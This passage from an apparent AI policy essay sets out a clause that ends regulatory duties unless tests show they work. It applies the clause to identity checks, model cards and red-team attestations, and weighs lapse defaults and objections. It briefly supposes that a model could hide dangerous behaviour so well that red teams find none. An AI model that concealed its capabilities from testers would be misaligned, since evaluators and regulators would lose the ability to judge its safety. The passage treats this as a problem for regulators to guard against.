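7. If the institute misses a test by 90 days, the duty ends. Where the harm is catastrophic, the duty continues, and the regulator must give the test and its budget to another tester.
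8. If a company obstructs a test, the duty continues for that company.
9. If the regulator finds that no valid metric exists, it must publish its reasons and reconsider them every year. The duty continues in the meantime.
10. If the harm rises after a duty ends, the regulator may restore the duty for one year while the institute tests the control again.

The right to substitute a better control matters most to a company that has already found one, because it could stop paying for the old control.

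#### Identity checks

The clause suits a know-your-customer (KYC) check on people applying to use a model's strongest hacking abilities. The metric would be the cost of getting and keeping one working account under a false identity. Suppose the minimum is $1,000, and in the first year testers have to spend at least $1,800 at every provider. In the second year they use a better image generator and get through one provider's check for $150.

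The regulator then has to work out whether the provider or the control is at fault. If the other providers' checks still cost $1,500 to defeat, the control works and the regulator should act against the weak provider. If even the most careful provider's check can be defeated for $150, the control has failed. The providers might repair it by reading the passport's chip instead of relying on a photograph. If that raises the cost of defeating the check to $1,300, the duty continues.

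This metric misses criminals who switch to open-weight models, so the institute should also give the best of those models the same hacking tests and end the check for any ability they match. Open models trail by only about half a year, so a yearly comparison would be too slow, but the institute could run one every three months at little cost.

#### Model cards and similar reports

For a transparency report, the institute could measure how much the report improves readers' predictions about a model's safeguards. Suppose the required improvement is 10 percentage points, and readers are right 80% of the time without the report and 82% with it. The report fails the test, but automatically ending the duty to publish it would be a mistake, because the metric leaves out other possible benefits, such as making developers more careful and legislators better informed.

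The clause could still apply to parts of a report. The institute would give some readers the full report and others a version missing one part, and the regulator would stop requiring parts that made no difference to any of the groups the report is meant to serve. The legislature would decide whether to keep the report as a whole. Keeping the reporting duty for a few more years would cost large developers little.

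#### Red-team attestations

The metric would be the share of a second team's discoveries that the first team had already reported. It works reasonably well for jailbreaks because testers tend to find many of them, but testing one model may not turn up enough. In the earlier example, the first team had reported 6 of the second team's 10 discoveries, so the first team's true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 88%. The institute would do better to pool results from several models, since 36 out of 60 would narrow the range to about 47% to 72%.

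If a model hides dangerous behaviour so well that neither team finds any, there is no share to calculate, and the regulator should not treat the result as a pass. Item 9 would apply, so the developer would continue testing but should not be allowed to advertise the attestation as evidence that the model was safe. This could go on for years, so the regulator would need to limit the cost of the required test and spend part of the levy on research into a better metric.

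### Choosing what happens if nobody runs the test

The table compares the expected loss from dropping a useful control with the cost of keeping a useless one, for two invented controls. Each costs $30 million a year and has a 50% chance of working. If it works, it prevents an average of $100 million of harm a year. One targets ordinary online fraud, and the other would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points.

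| | Ordinary fraud | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Net yearly benefit if the control works | $70 million | $70 million |
| Years before anyone corrects a wrong lapse | 1 | 5 |
| Expected loss from dropping a useful control | 0.5 × $70 million × 1 = $35 million | 0.5 × $70 million × 5 = $175 million |
| Years before anyone drops a useless control | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of keeping a useless control | 0.5 × $30 million × 5 = $75 million | 0.5 × $30 million × 5 = $75 million |
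| Better default | Lapse | Stay |

The yearly figures are identical, so the answers differ only because people would notice a mistake sooner in one case than in the other. If fraud rises after the control lapses, banks and customers will report it within months, and the regulator can restore the duty. A 0.1-point rise in the yearly chance of a disaster will not show up in the statistics, and there may be no clear sign of it until a disaster happens.

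The answer also depends on the chance that the control works. With the other numbers unchanged, the fraud control should stay if that chance is above 68%, and the catastrophe control should lapse if it is below 30%. Even a catastrophic harm therefore doesn't justify keeping every control proposed against it. However, these averages don't account for the fact that a society can recover more easily from many small losses than from one enormous loss. This is a reason to keep a catastrophe control even if its chance of working is somewhat below 30%.

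Whether an untested control lapses or stays by default also affects whether it gets tested. If it lapses, companies that dislike the duty will hope for delay. If it stays, officials can put the test off indefinitely, as the Treasury did with its overdue reviews of cash reporting. The model clause therefore continues the duty for any company that obstructs a test and takes the budget away from an institute that misses one.

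### Objections

Developers and vendors may lobby over the test instead of the rule. A developer that wants to drop a duty would gain from a minimum that no control could reach, and a vendor of identity checks would gain from a very low one. The regulator can limit this by fixing the metric and the minimum before the test, when nobody yet knows which numbers would produce the result they want. It should also publish every request to change them. Lobbying would continue, but a proposal to lower a minimum from $1,000 to $200 is easier for outsiders to understand than a change to a long set of procedures.

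Companies could also invest less in complying with a duty if they don't know how long it will last. Suppose a company can buy a good identity system for $12 million and expects to use it for six years, which works out to $2 million a year. If the duty might end after two years, the company has to allow for a cost of $6 million a year, and may buy a cheaper and worse system. A published minimum helps because the company can test a system before buying it, and a system that does well is likely to remain acceptable. Advance notice also helps. The FRONTIER Act would give companies at least 180 days before a new compute or revenue threshold took effect, and a re-test clause could do the same for a new metric. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, which is plausible for companies of that size but less so for a small firm that builds safety tools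 for them.

The cost of testing could hurt small companies more. If ten companies split a $10 million programme equally, each would pay $1 million. If they paid in proportion to revenue, and their revenues totalled $100 billion, a company with $600 million would pay $60,000. Staff time is harder to share. Where many small providers buy the same identity check from one vendor, the institute could test that product thoroughly once and visit only a sample of the providers. It could not exempt small providers altogether, because criminals would look for the weakest one.

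The most serious objection is that a government that dislikes regulation could cut the institute's budget, wait for it to miss its tests and let the controls lapse without ever arguing that they were useless. Even an ordinary revision can give companies an opening to lobby for further changes. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act added two bans but delayed other duties. The campaign group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), argues that the amendments weakened the Act and will encourage industry to lobby for more changes to digital rules.

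The clause offers some protection against a hostile government. A levy makes the institute less dependent on yearly budgets, and a missed test does not end a duty aimed at a catastrophic harm. For ordinary harms, a court could order a test that officials were deliberately withholding, if the statute let affected people sue. The government could still appoint a poor tester or set a minimum that no control could meet. Legislators who expect this should replace the automatic lapse with a required vote on the test results, though some useless controls will then survive.
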